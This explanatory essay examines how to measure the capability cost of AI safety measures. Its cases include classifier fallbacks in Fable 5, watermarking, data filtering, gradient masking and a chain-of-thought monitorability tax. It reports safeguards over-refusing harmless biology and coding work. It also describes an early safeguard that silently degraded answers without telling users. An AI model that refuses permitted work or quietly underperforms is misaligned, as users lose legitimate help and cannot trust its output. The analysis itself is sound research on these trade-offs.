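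The two products make an unusually good experiment. Mythos 5 is the baseline model and Fable 5 the treated one, and the classifiers are the main difference between them. (Both have had the same safety training, so the comparison leaves out whatever that training cost.) Let d be the share of tasks that the classifiers divert, m the unrestricted model's average score on those tasks, and f the fallback model's average score on them. If the classifiers leave the other tasks alone, then

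capability cost with refusals = d × m

capability cost with fallback = d × (m − f)

Suppose the classifiers divert 10 of 100 tasks, and that Mythos 5 would have solved 8 of those 10, while Opus 4.8, the fallback, solves 6. A user loses 8 points without the fallback and 2 with it. Outside testers could measure how many tasks were diverted and how many of those Opus 4.8 solved, but not how many Mythos 5 would have solved, because they had no access to it.

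Anthropic did have access to both. Its summary of results gives scores for the two products on four tests, in percent:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (a harder version) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

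The first three differences are tiny. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a classifier, after which Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task, and Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. If the whole loss came from those attempts, Mythos 5 would have scored about 18 points higher on them than Fable 5 with the Opus 4.8 fallback (3.7 / 0.209). That is much more than Mythos 5's overall lead of 5.3 points over Opus 4.8.

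One explanation is that the classifiers divert the tasks on which the stronger model has its largest advantage, since they screen for cybersecurity work and Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at parts of it. Taking over another model's half-finished task may also be harder than starting afresh. The difference could also be due to chance. Each model made 445 attempts, and if they were all independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.3 points. Both models attempted the same 89 tasks, so comparing them task by task would give a more precise answer.

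The four tests leave out biology, the subject with the most diversions. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Anthropic's summary gives scores of 46.1% for Mythos 5 and 40% for Opus 4.8, but none for Fable 5. Anthropic says elsewhere in the document that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 when its classifiers trigger. If they triggered on every question, a user with fallback would lose about 6 points, and a user without it would lose all 46.

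### Three ways to score the same model

Outside testers had to decide what to do with the flagged requests. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity, so Vals AI had Opus 4.8 answer those instead. This mainly affected four of its tests, including Terminal-Bench and GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. In September it reported both sets of scores for the next version in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The table shows some of the results, in percent. The Fable 5 figures come from *The Batch*, which gives 75.14 where Vals AI's own page gives 75.15.

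| Model and test | Fallback answers counted | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14 | 74.92 |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index (overall) | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the stricter rule removed about 75 correct answers and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had supplied those answers, so the classifiers must have diverted at least 38% of the questions to it. The overall index changed by only 0.22 points, because the affected subjects make up little of it. For the same reason, a collapse in a single subject is hard to see in an MMLU total.

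Neither column measures the capability cost, and neither does the difference between them. In the notation above, that difference is d × f, the part of the score that came from the fallback model's answers. If Opus 4.8 had got every diverted question wrong, the capability cost would have been at its largest, but the two columns would have been identical, and a reader might have concluded that the classifiers had no effect on capability.

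Artificial Analysis (2026), which helped Anthropic by evaluating Fable 5 before its release, published only blended scores, which include answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 ranked first on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with a score of 64.9. About 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, and 9% of the questions fell back.

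A blended score fairly describes what a customer with fallback gets, but it makes the classifiers' effect on capability look small when the fallback model is good. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis had Fable 5 a little more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's own run without tools had Mythos 5 ahead of Opus 4.8 by 9.2 points. As a rough estimate, the difference between these leads suggests that the classifiers lower the score by about 2 points or less. Using leads over the same older model removes some of the difference between the two testers' methods. The direct gap between Mythos 5's 59.0% and Fable 5's 53% is 6 points, but much of it probably comes from the test conditions, because Opus 4.8 also scored several points higher in Anthropic's run.

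The third option is to score only the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself. This score gives some information about the model's ability, but it leaves out the tasks where the safety measure had an effect. The remaining tasks may also be easier or harder than the full set, so the score cannot be compared with another model's score on all the tasks.

Some testers never had to choose a scoring rule because they did not run their evaluations. Anthropic requires users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect misuse. *The Batch* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

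### Why diverted tasks are a poor comparison group

The capability cost of diverting tasks is the gap between what Mythos 5 would have scored on them and what the product scored. Comparing the tasks that Fable 5 finished with those that Opus 4.8 took over can overstate this cost, because classifiers don't pick tasks at random and the diverted tasks may be harder. Suppose Fable 5 solves 70% of the tasks it keeps, the product solves 40% of the diverted tasks, and Mythos 5 would have solved 45% of those. The cost appears to be 30 points on the diverted tasks by that comparison, but it is actually 5 points. If a fifth of all tasks are diverted, the overall cost is 1 point instead of 6.

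The SRE Bench result for Fable 5.1 has this problem. A fallback model assisted on 195 of the 262 tasks in the test, which is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The two published scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%) and that 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). The fallback models may be much weaker at this work, or the tasks that look like cybersecurity may be much harder, and the scores fit either explanation.

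*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,490 professional tasks, based on projects that had taken experts days or weeks. An AI agent works on a virtual computer, and a program checks the files it produces. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the results for Fable 5 running in Claude Code. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed without interference, 17.6% on tasks where the classifiers brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

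OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can help show whether the diverted tasks were harder, since Anthropic's classifiers had no effect on it. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and 24.0% of all the tasks, so it must have done at least as well on the diverted ones. This suggests that they were not harder, and that some of Fable 5's drop from 22.8% to 17.6% is probably a real loss. If the unrestricted model would also have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, the capability cost on the whole benchmark is 0.8 points. But GPT-5.5 may be good at different things, and only a run of Mythos 5 on the same tasks would settle how much of the drop is real.

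The article's numbers are also inconsistent. The article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would make the overall pass rate 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% would mean that the classifiers diverted only about 15%. Perhaps the 35% counts any task with a refusal, including some that ended up in the undisturbed group, or perhaps the rates come from different sets of tasks. The 0.8-point estimate is uncertain until the evaluators' own figures resolve this. If 35% of the tasks were diverted, the estimate would be 1.8 points.

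Anthropic suspended access to both models some time after launch, and when it restored Fable 5, it had added another cybersecurity classifier. This happened to allow a cleaner comparison. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's results before and after on the same benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, the score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, which was still 9.5 points above Opus 4.8. Nearly all of the loss was in one of the test's two parts, diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on the other part, connecting software together, fell by only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional services work, the score barely changed (43.6% before, 43.3% after).

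The tasks were the same in both runs, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the drop. Mercor attributes it to the new classifier flagging more harmless coding and debugging requests. Other product changes between the runs could have contributed, but only if they impaired fault diagnosis and almost nothing else. The June version of Fable 5 used as the baseline already had classifiers, so the 10-point drop does not include their effect.

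### Five per cent of sessions and nearly all of biology

In its launch post, Anthropic said that the classifiers were deliberately cautious and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, it said, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic also said that most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 would trigger a fallback. *The Batch* reported that Vals AI had found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

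These figures measure different things. Suppose 2% of all sessions concern biology and the classifiers stop every one. Biology then adds only two percentage points to the rate for all sessions, but a biologist who uses the product for work is blocked every time. The rate for all sessions mostly reflects what typical customers do, and they seldom ask about biology.

A session rate also depends on how people respond to the classifiers. A biologist whose requests always fall back to Opus 4.8 will probably stop choosing Fable 5, which costs twice as much. The fallback rate then goes down, even though the product is no more useful to biologists. To avoid this, a developer could measure the rate among people who work in a given field, or run the classifiers silently on requests sent to an older model that does not use them.

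On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

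An 85% reduction in fallbacks can therefore leave some users with no improvement. Of 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, for example, 900 could have come from patients and students and 100 from drug researchers. If the new classifier lets through 850 of the first group's requests and none of the second's, fallbacks drop by 85%, but all 100 of the researchers' requests still trigger them. Reporting the rate separately for everyday, clinical and research questions would show which users had benefited.

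Whether all of this counts as a capability cost depends on what Anthropic intended. Its announcement divides blocked requests into harmful ones, dual-use ones (which could serve good or bad purposes), and ones that are very likely harmless but blocked as a safety margin. Blocking the last group is a capability cost by any definition. Anthropic blocks the dual-use group on purpose, but most of the people who send such requests may be legitimate researchers, who still lose capabilities they could use. Anthropic has separate programmes that give vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions.

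Vals AI still found frequent refusals with Fable 5.1 in September on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity. LatchBio, a company that makes software for analysing biological data, reported that the model's safeguards refused harmless biology tasks as well as dangerous ones. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun the analysis. In a typical case of this kind, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (word fragments). A count of refused tasks leaves out that wasted work, and LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model to avoid losing it.

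### A safeguard that produced no refusals

All these measurements rely on knowing when a classifier has triggered. For a short time, one of Fable 5's safeguards gave no such signal. Anthropic added it to avoid helping other companies build frontier models, which might not have adequate safeguards of their own. The original version changed the model's capabilities while the model was running, without telling users, instead of refusing requests for such help or passing them to Opus 4.8.

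The launch post's list of classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but left out the safeguard for AI development, which the original system card did describe. On June 11, two days after launch, Anthropic revised the card and noted in its list of changes that it had also changed the safeguard itself, which now triggers a fallback to an Opus model like the others. The revised card says that the safeguard targets narrow areas, such as building pretraining systems and designing AI chips, and should not affect most AI research. It also says that early prototypes of the original version caused repeated reasoning failures, but does not report how the launched version affected task performance.

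A hidden reduction in ability is harder to measure than a refusal. A tester would see an ordinary wrong answer and attribute it to the model rather than to the safety measure. None of the three scoring rules would help, because no tasks would be flagged to count as failures, leave out or attribute to another model. The loss would show only in a comparison with the unrestricted model on the same tasks, which outsiders could not run.

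With a visible fallback, a tester can at least find the affected tasks. Vals AI's RSI Index consists of five tasks in which an agent does language-model research and development. Fable 5.1 ranked first with 35.03%, compared with 32.10% for the older Opus 5. The safeguard did not remove Fable 5.1's lead on that test, but the model might have scored higher without it.

### Measurements on live traffic

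Benchmarks contain only the tasks their makers chose, so to find out how often a safety measure affects real users, a developer can run it on live traffic, the requests that customers send. Anthropic did this with an earlier generation of its classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) by Sharma and colleagues. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. On live traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

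Neither an accuracy test nor a refusal count would include that second figure. Anthropic reduced both figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The new system first applies a check that takes little computing to every exchange, and sends only the suspicious ones to a more thorough classifier. It needed about a fortieth of the computing of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

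The 0.38-point refusal figure is an increase over the unprotected model, while the 0.05% figure is a rate, so the two measure slightly different things. Neither is directly comparable with the 5% for Fable 5, which counts every session with at least one flagged request, however many requests the session contains. Fable 5's figure is still much larger, probably mainly because the earlier classifiers targeted a narrow range of weapons-related content, whereas those on Fable 5 covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity.

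Live traffic is good for estimating how often a classifier triggers, since a large company has millions of requests to count. To find out which flagged requests were harmless, someone has to read a sample and judge them, which is difficult for dual-use questions. If harmful requests are very rare, nearly all of the flagged ones will be false alarms, so a classifier with a low refusal rate can still be usually wrong when it triggers. A low rate does limit how many requests false alarms can affect, to at most one in 2,000 if the rate is 0.05%.

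Some safety measures, such as watermarking, cause no refusals but might make every answer slightly worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text slightly changes how a model chooses among likely next words, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can use to identify AI-written text. To test whether this lowered quality, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, watermarked a random share of the Gemini assistant's responses and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on responses with and without the watermark. Over about 20 million responses, the rates differed by 0.02% or less, and neither difference was statistically significant.

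Random assignment avoids the selection problem in the Fable 5 comparisons because the two groups of requests differ systematically only in the watermark. The sample is also thousands of times larger than most benchmarks, which makes very small changes in the average detectable.

An average over all traffic can still hide a serious loss for a few users. Suppose half of 20 million responses have the watermark and users normally give a thumbs-down to 1% of responses. The experiment would usually detect an overall rise of about 0.012 percentage points or more. Suppose also that the watermark damages answers in one specialised subject, which makes up 0.1% of requests, and raises the thumbs-down rate there from 1% to 5%. The overall rate would rise by only 0.004 points, and the experiment would probably miss it. Sorting the responses by subject would reveal the loss, because each group would have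 10,000 responses in that subject, enough to make a fivefold rise in the thumbs-down rate obvious.

Sorting cannot correct for errors that users don't notice. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract may be pleased with a fluent answer that leaves out an important clause. Most users also never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may not be typical. A live experiment with these ratings can show that users are about as satisfied as before, but detecting a loss of accuracy requires a test with known answers.

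## Stating the cost as extra or lost compute

A developer cannot easily compare a one-point loss on MMLU with a 0.38-point rise in refusals, or weigh either against a budget. Some researchers therefore convert capability costs into compute, the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. They work out either how much extra compute the treated model needs to match the untreated one, or how much less training compute would have given an untreated model the same performance as the treated one.

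### Extra compute at inference

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposed measuring the performance tax at inference, when a trained model answers requests. If the treated model needs T% more inference compute to match the baseline's score on a task, the tax on that task is T%. The developer can spend the extra compute on best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a test program or a second model picks one. If the developer always has to take the better of two answers, the tax is 100%.

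Leike's other example was taking the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, which he counted as a 40% tax. A reader pointed out that the correct figure is 30%. The model writes four answers on a tenth of the tasks and one on the rest, so it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the baseline's compute. If a share q of tasks needs n answers and the others need one, then

tax = q × (n − 1)

How many answers a model needs depends partly on how easy it is to recognise a good one. Suppose the treated model has a 60% chance of solving any given programming problem, and a set of tests reliably shows which programs work. Two independent attempts succeed 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time, so if the baseline solved 84% in one attempt, matching it takes twice the compute, a tax of 100%. Essays have no such test, and if a second model chooses among them no better than at random, extra attempts don't improve the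 result. The second model's compute should also be included in the total.

Leike preferred this unit because it translates into money. He argued that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that a much higher tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of the development cost.

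Compute can also express a gain. Leike notes that people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Because compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the preferred model used about 99% less compute per token. As with InstructGPT's other gains over GPT-3, the baseline is a raw model. Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax.

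### Lost compute in training

The training version relies on a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's loss to its training compute. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A common form of the curve is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is the training compute. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, A × C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, A and a by training several ordinary models with different budgets and fitting the curve to their losses.

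Suppose the treated model used compute C and ended with loss Lₜ. To find the compute Cₑ that would have given an ordinary model the same loss, set L(Cₑ) equal to Lₜ and solve:

Cₑ = (A / (Lₜ − E))^(1/a)

Dividing by the compute actually used makes A cancel:

Cₑ / C = ((L(C) − E) / (Lₜ − E))^(1/a)

If the safety measure raised the reducible loss by a fraction r, this becomes

share of compute left = (1 + r)^(−1/a)

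If reducible loss rises by 5%, the share of training compute left is 1.05^(−20), or 38%, when a = 0.05, and 72% when a = 0.15. The same damage therefore counts as losing 62% of the training compute in one case and 28% in the other.

| Rise in reducible loss | Compute left if a = 0.05 | If a = 0.10 | If a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| 5% | 38% | 61% | 72% |
| 10% | 15% | 39% | 53% |

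When the exponent is small, even a slight improvement takes a great deal of compute, so slight damage is equivalent to a large loss of compute. The result depends largely on the fitted exponent, which often comes from only a handful of models, so two teams could measure the same rise in loss and report very different compute equivalents. A small exponent also magnifies noise. With a = 0.05, a 0.5% change in reducible loss, which might come from the random seed alone, changes the result by almost 10%. Papers that report a compute equivalent should therefore also give the exponent and an estimate of its uncertainty.

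Papers report the result in several ways. A model with 38% of its compute left has lost 62%, which can also be stated as a slowdown of about 2.6 times (1 / 0.38). If more training helped the treated model as much as it helps an ordinary one, making up the loss would take about 2.6 times the original compute, or 163% extra. A "62% penalty" and a "163% tax" can therefore describe the same loss.

### GPT-4 with reconstructed activations

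An early use of the training version came from interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers, called activations, represent. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's activations using a few features from a very large set, then rebuilds the activations from those features alone. If researchers can work out what each feature represents, they can follow part of what the model is computing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations from five-sixths of the way through the network.

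To see how much the features missed, they ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By the formula above, reducible loss rose 12% if a = 0.05, and 41% if a = 0.15.

Earlier researchers had used a scale on which 0% is the model's loss when all the activations at that point are set to zero, and 100% is its normal loss. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on that scale. The two results are compatible, because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. If zeroing added 10 to the loss, for instance, a score of 98.2% would mean a rise of 0.18, which can be equivalent to losing most of a large model's training compute. For this reason, Gao and colleagues proposed the compute equivalent as a more natural measure.

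All of this loss is unintended, since a perfect autoencoder would reproduce the activations exactly. The loss, equivalent to 90% of the pretraining compute, is what GPT-4 would have lost in 2024 if it had relied only on the features this autoencoder found. Nobody used this as a safety measure in a product. The loss was also measured on passages of 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

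Other interpretability researchers report the cost differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much the same kind of substitution raises the loss, which needs no fitted curve but is harder to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the benefit of sparse models, which have few nonzero weights, over ordinary models with about the same pretraining loss. The part of the network needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. This comparison also needs no fitted curve, but it does not show how much extra compute the sparse models needed to reach the same loss.

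### Removing medicine and biology during pretraining

The training version suits data filtering because researchers can pretrain small models with and without the filter and compare their losses. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of a model while leaving in everything else, including biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which models of the size they could train would have barely learned even without a filter.

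Rathi and Radford used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages. In one version, the model still read those tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. For comparison, they also removed whole documents that a second classifier judged to be medical. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each version of the data, then found how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers.

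At the largest model size, replacing individual tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. This loss was intended, so a larger slowdown means the filter worked better, whereas in the autoencoder experiment it would have been a worse result.

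The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size, and the largest model used about 890 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be smaller than the smallest one, so the figure seems to depend on extrapolating the baseline's line beyond the measured points.

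Loss on medical text may also exaggerate the effect, because the method withholds training on those tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on two sets of medical exam questions. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing, so they do seem to have lacked the medical knowledge.

The paper reports the unintended loss of capability in other units. The filtered models did about as well as the baseline on MMLU questions outside medicine, apart from a slight fall in biology, and their answers to general requests were very slightly worse. A 7,000-fold slowdown can't be compared directly with a slight fall in a test score. But the paper also plots the models' loss against compute for biology and other non-medical text, so a reader with the underlying numbers could convert the unintended effects there into lost compute too.

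In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) express both kinds of loss as amounts of compute. Their method, selective gradient masking, collects the unwanted knowledge in one part of the model, which the developer can then delete. The method came out of a research programme at Anthropic, and they tested it by removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia.

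Before training, the researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology (one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units). Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to do without them. They trained the whole model as usual on the remaining articles, since some of them would contain biology that the labels had missed. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

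They compared the result with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To convert losses into compute, they trained four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters and fitted a separate curve for each kind of text. The table shows the percentage of compute lost.

| Method | Biology (intended) | Neighbouring subjects (unintended) | General knowledge (unintended) |
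|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 95–96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The negative figures are gains. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained on more history, geography and culture in place of biology. The masked model still trained on biology but then lost what it had learned, which helps to explain why it did slightly worse than the baseline on general knowledge. The paper gives this shortfall in compute as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The discrepancy is unsurprising, because at exponents between 0.05 and 0.15, losing 5% of compute raises reducible loss by only 0.3% to 0.8%.

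Shilov and colleagues used curves without a floor, which assumes that E = 0. This hardly matters for a small loss of compute, because a curve fitted without a floor is flatter and its smaller exponent compensates. It matters more for the 99% figure, which corresponds to less compute than the smallest of the four ordinary models used. After the deletion, the model might also give biology words such low probabilities that the model's loss would rise enormously, even though a simple adjustment could undo this. To avoid a false result, they fitted that adjustment before measuring the loss.

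Whether a loss is intended can depend on the user. Before the deletion, the model still has its biology knowledge, and Shilov and colleagues suggest offering that version to trusted users such as medical researchers. Any loss in biology in that version is unintended, and with the full method the loss was 85%, because biology articles could train only a small part of the network. Less strict masking made the version much better at biology with little harm to other subjects, and the later deletion still removed most of the biology knowledge.

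### The monitorability tax

A second model can monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well such a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that differed by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes before answering, and compared models with the same average pass rate on tests of those subjects.

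A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. It also used more inference compute, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax" in a post. Later in the post, OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer with compute to spare could instead let the larger model reason for longer, and it would usually score slightly higher than the smaller model with the same compute.

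An invented example shows how the two meanings are related. Suppose the large model solves 60% of problems with one unit of compute and 70% with three. The small model needs two units to solve 60%, and solves 68% with three. A developer who switches to the small model and keeps the score at 60% needs twice as much compute, a tax of 100%. A developer who uses three units either way loses two percentage points, which is the tax in the other sense. Both figures describe an unintended loss, so anyone who quotes "the monitorability tax" needs to state which one they mean.

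OpenAI describes the capability loss as small but does not give a single figure for it. It trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the pattern of the others, which may be chance. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the tax could differ on other subjects. OpenAI also did not count the extra time users wait for a long chain of thought. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that gains in monitorability during reinforcement learning depend strongly on the training data, which is another reason not to assume that the tax measured on one model family applies to another.

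### What more compute can restore

Compute equivalents let researchers compare methods as different as filtering and masking, provided the task and the baseline are the same. They also express losses in the same units as a compute budget. For example, a loss of 5% of GPT-3's pretraining compute would be about three times the compute OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

Even so, the training figure can understate the total extra compute, because developers usually spend part of a larger training budget on a larger model. If they increase model size and training text in the same proportion, a compute budget 2.7 times as large gives a model about 1.6 times the size, which needs about 60% more compute for every token it generates. The extra training happens once, but the extra inference continues for as long as the model is in use.

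A more serious difficulty is that lost compute and extra compute are interchangeable only if the treated model follows the same learning curve as an ordinary one, but with a delay. Lost compute can be calculated for almost any damaged model, because some weaker ordinary model will have the same loss, but there may be no amount of extra compute that brings the treated model up to the baseline. Suppose the baseline's loss on medical text is 2.0 and the filtered data contain so little medicine that no model trained on them could get below 2.1. Extra compute would then never close the gap. Rathi and Radford's models showed a milder form of this problem. On medical text, the filtered models improved more slowly with compute than the unfiltered ones, so the slowdown grew with model size, and the figure of 7,000 applies only to the largest model.

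Restoring a lost ability by retraining can take much less compute than the lost-compute figure suggests. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on a mixture that was half biology until they matched the baseline on biology again. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, or about 184 million tokens in all. That is around 5% of the 3.7 billion tokens of the original training, although the lost-compute figure for the model on biology was 99%. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts activations on hazardous text, needed only 13 million tokens of biology. The lost-compute figure measures how little of the ability is left, not how hard it is to restore. Restoring it takes biology text as well as compute.

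Most of these figures depend on average loss, which dilutes damage concentrated in one subject, just as an MMLU total does. Suppose a specialised subject makes up 0.1% of the test text, and a safety measure doubles the loss there from 2.5 to 5 and changes nothing else. The average rises by 0.0025. If the reducible loss was 0.8, it has risen by 0.3%, which is equivalent to losing about 6% of the compute at a = 0.05 and 2% at a = 0.15. A reader could not tell this from a slight weakening in every subject. Splitting the test text by subject helps, but it gives several figures for one model. Shilov and colleagues' masked model lost the equivalent of 99%, 38% or 5% of its compute depending on the text, and a chemist and a historian would need different figures.

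Average loss is also a poor measure of the capability cost of safety training. An assistant may lose no knowledge and still predict web pages less well, because it has learned to write like an assistant. Researchers would have to plot a benchmark score against compute instead, and the result would be affected by the benchmark's noise and by its failure to test some abilities.

Sometimes no amount of extra inference compute can restore the capability that a safety measure removes. For example, a baseline model might have an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, while two treated models both average 60 correct answers. The first treated model has become less reliable and has a 60% chance on every question. The second can no longer answer 25 of the questions but still has an 80% chance on each of the other 75. The table shows the three models' expected scores when a perfect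 checker picks the best of several independent answers.

| Answers per question | Less reliable model | Model with deleted knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 84 | 72 |
| 4 | 97 | 74.9 |
| No limit | 100 | 75 |

The first model gets back to the baseline's 80 points when it gives two answers per question, so its tax is 100%. The second can never score above 75, so it has no finite tax under Leike's measure. An ordinary benchmark would have recorded the same 20-point drop for both.

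A model might produce a fact it never learned by luck, perhaps once in a million attempts, but the checker would have to know the fact already to pick out that answer. Longer reasoning helps when the missing fact follows from others that the model still has. It would do little to help a model find the correct dose of an unfamiliar drug. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and if asked for a hundred more answers, it would probably get them all wrong.

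A user can sometimes supply the missing knowledge by putting a textbook chapter in the prompt. The extra effort and compute needed are then finite again, because the user only has to find the text and run the model on it. Shilov and colleagues expect this to work on their masked models too, both for legitimate users and for people with harmful aims.

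## Elicitation gaps: telling a lost ability from one the test failed to draw out

A treated model can score badly because it has lost an ability or because the test did not draw the ability out. A single accuracy figure cannot tell these apart, as *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out in a study of models that get worse at old tasks while learning new ones. Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, by prompting, examples, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best score a model could reach with thorough elicitation and the score a test obtains, so

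observed score = best achievable score − elicitation gap

Writing this out for both models and subtracting gives

observed cost = true loss + treated model's gap − baseline's gap

where the true loss is the difference between the two best achievable scores. The observed cost is correct only when the two gaps are equal.

Suppose the baseline model could reach 80 but scores 70, while the treated model could reach 78 and scores 75. The elicitation gaps are 10 and 3, so the observed cost is 2 + 3 − 10 = −5. A results table would show a gain of 5 points, although the treated model has lost 2 points of ability. A test can also overstate the cost. If both models could reach 80 but the treated model now answers in full sentences, a scoring program that accepts only a bare number may mark many of its correct answers wrong.

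| Example | Baseline: best / observed | Treated model: best / observed | True loss | Observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training narrows the gap | 80 / 70 | 78 / 75 | 2 | −5 |
| Answer format changes | 80 / 78 | 80 / 60 | 0 | 18 |

### How assistant training can hide a loss

A raw pretrained model that continues the prompt instead of answering it, as GPT-3 did, has a large elicitation gap. Assistant training narrows the gap, even if it also destroys some ability. The training data may also include examples of the tasks in the test. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports a search of the training data for Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants built from LLaMA. Both did better than LLaMA on tasks with more than one example in that data.

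The distortion can be very large. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave base models and their fine-tuned versions the same short training before testing them. The training starts with reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. The model then answers each benchmark question many times and receives a reward for giving its most common answer, so it never sees the benchmark's correct answers.

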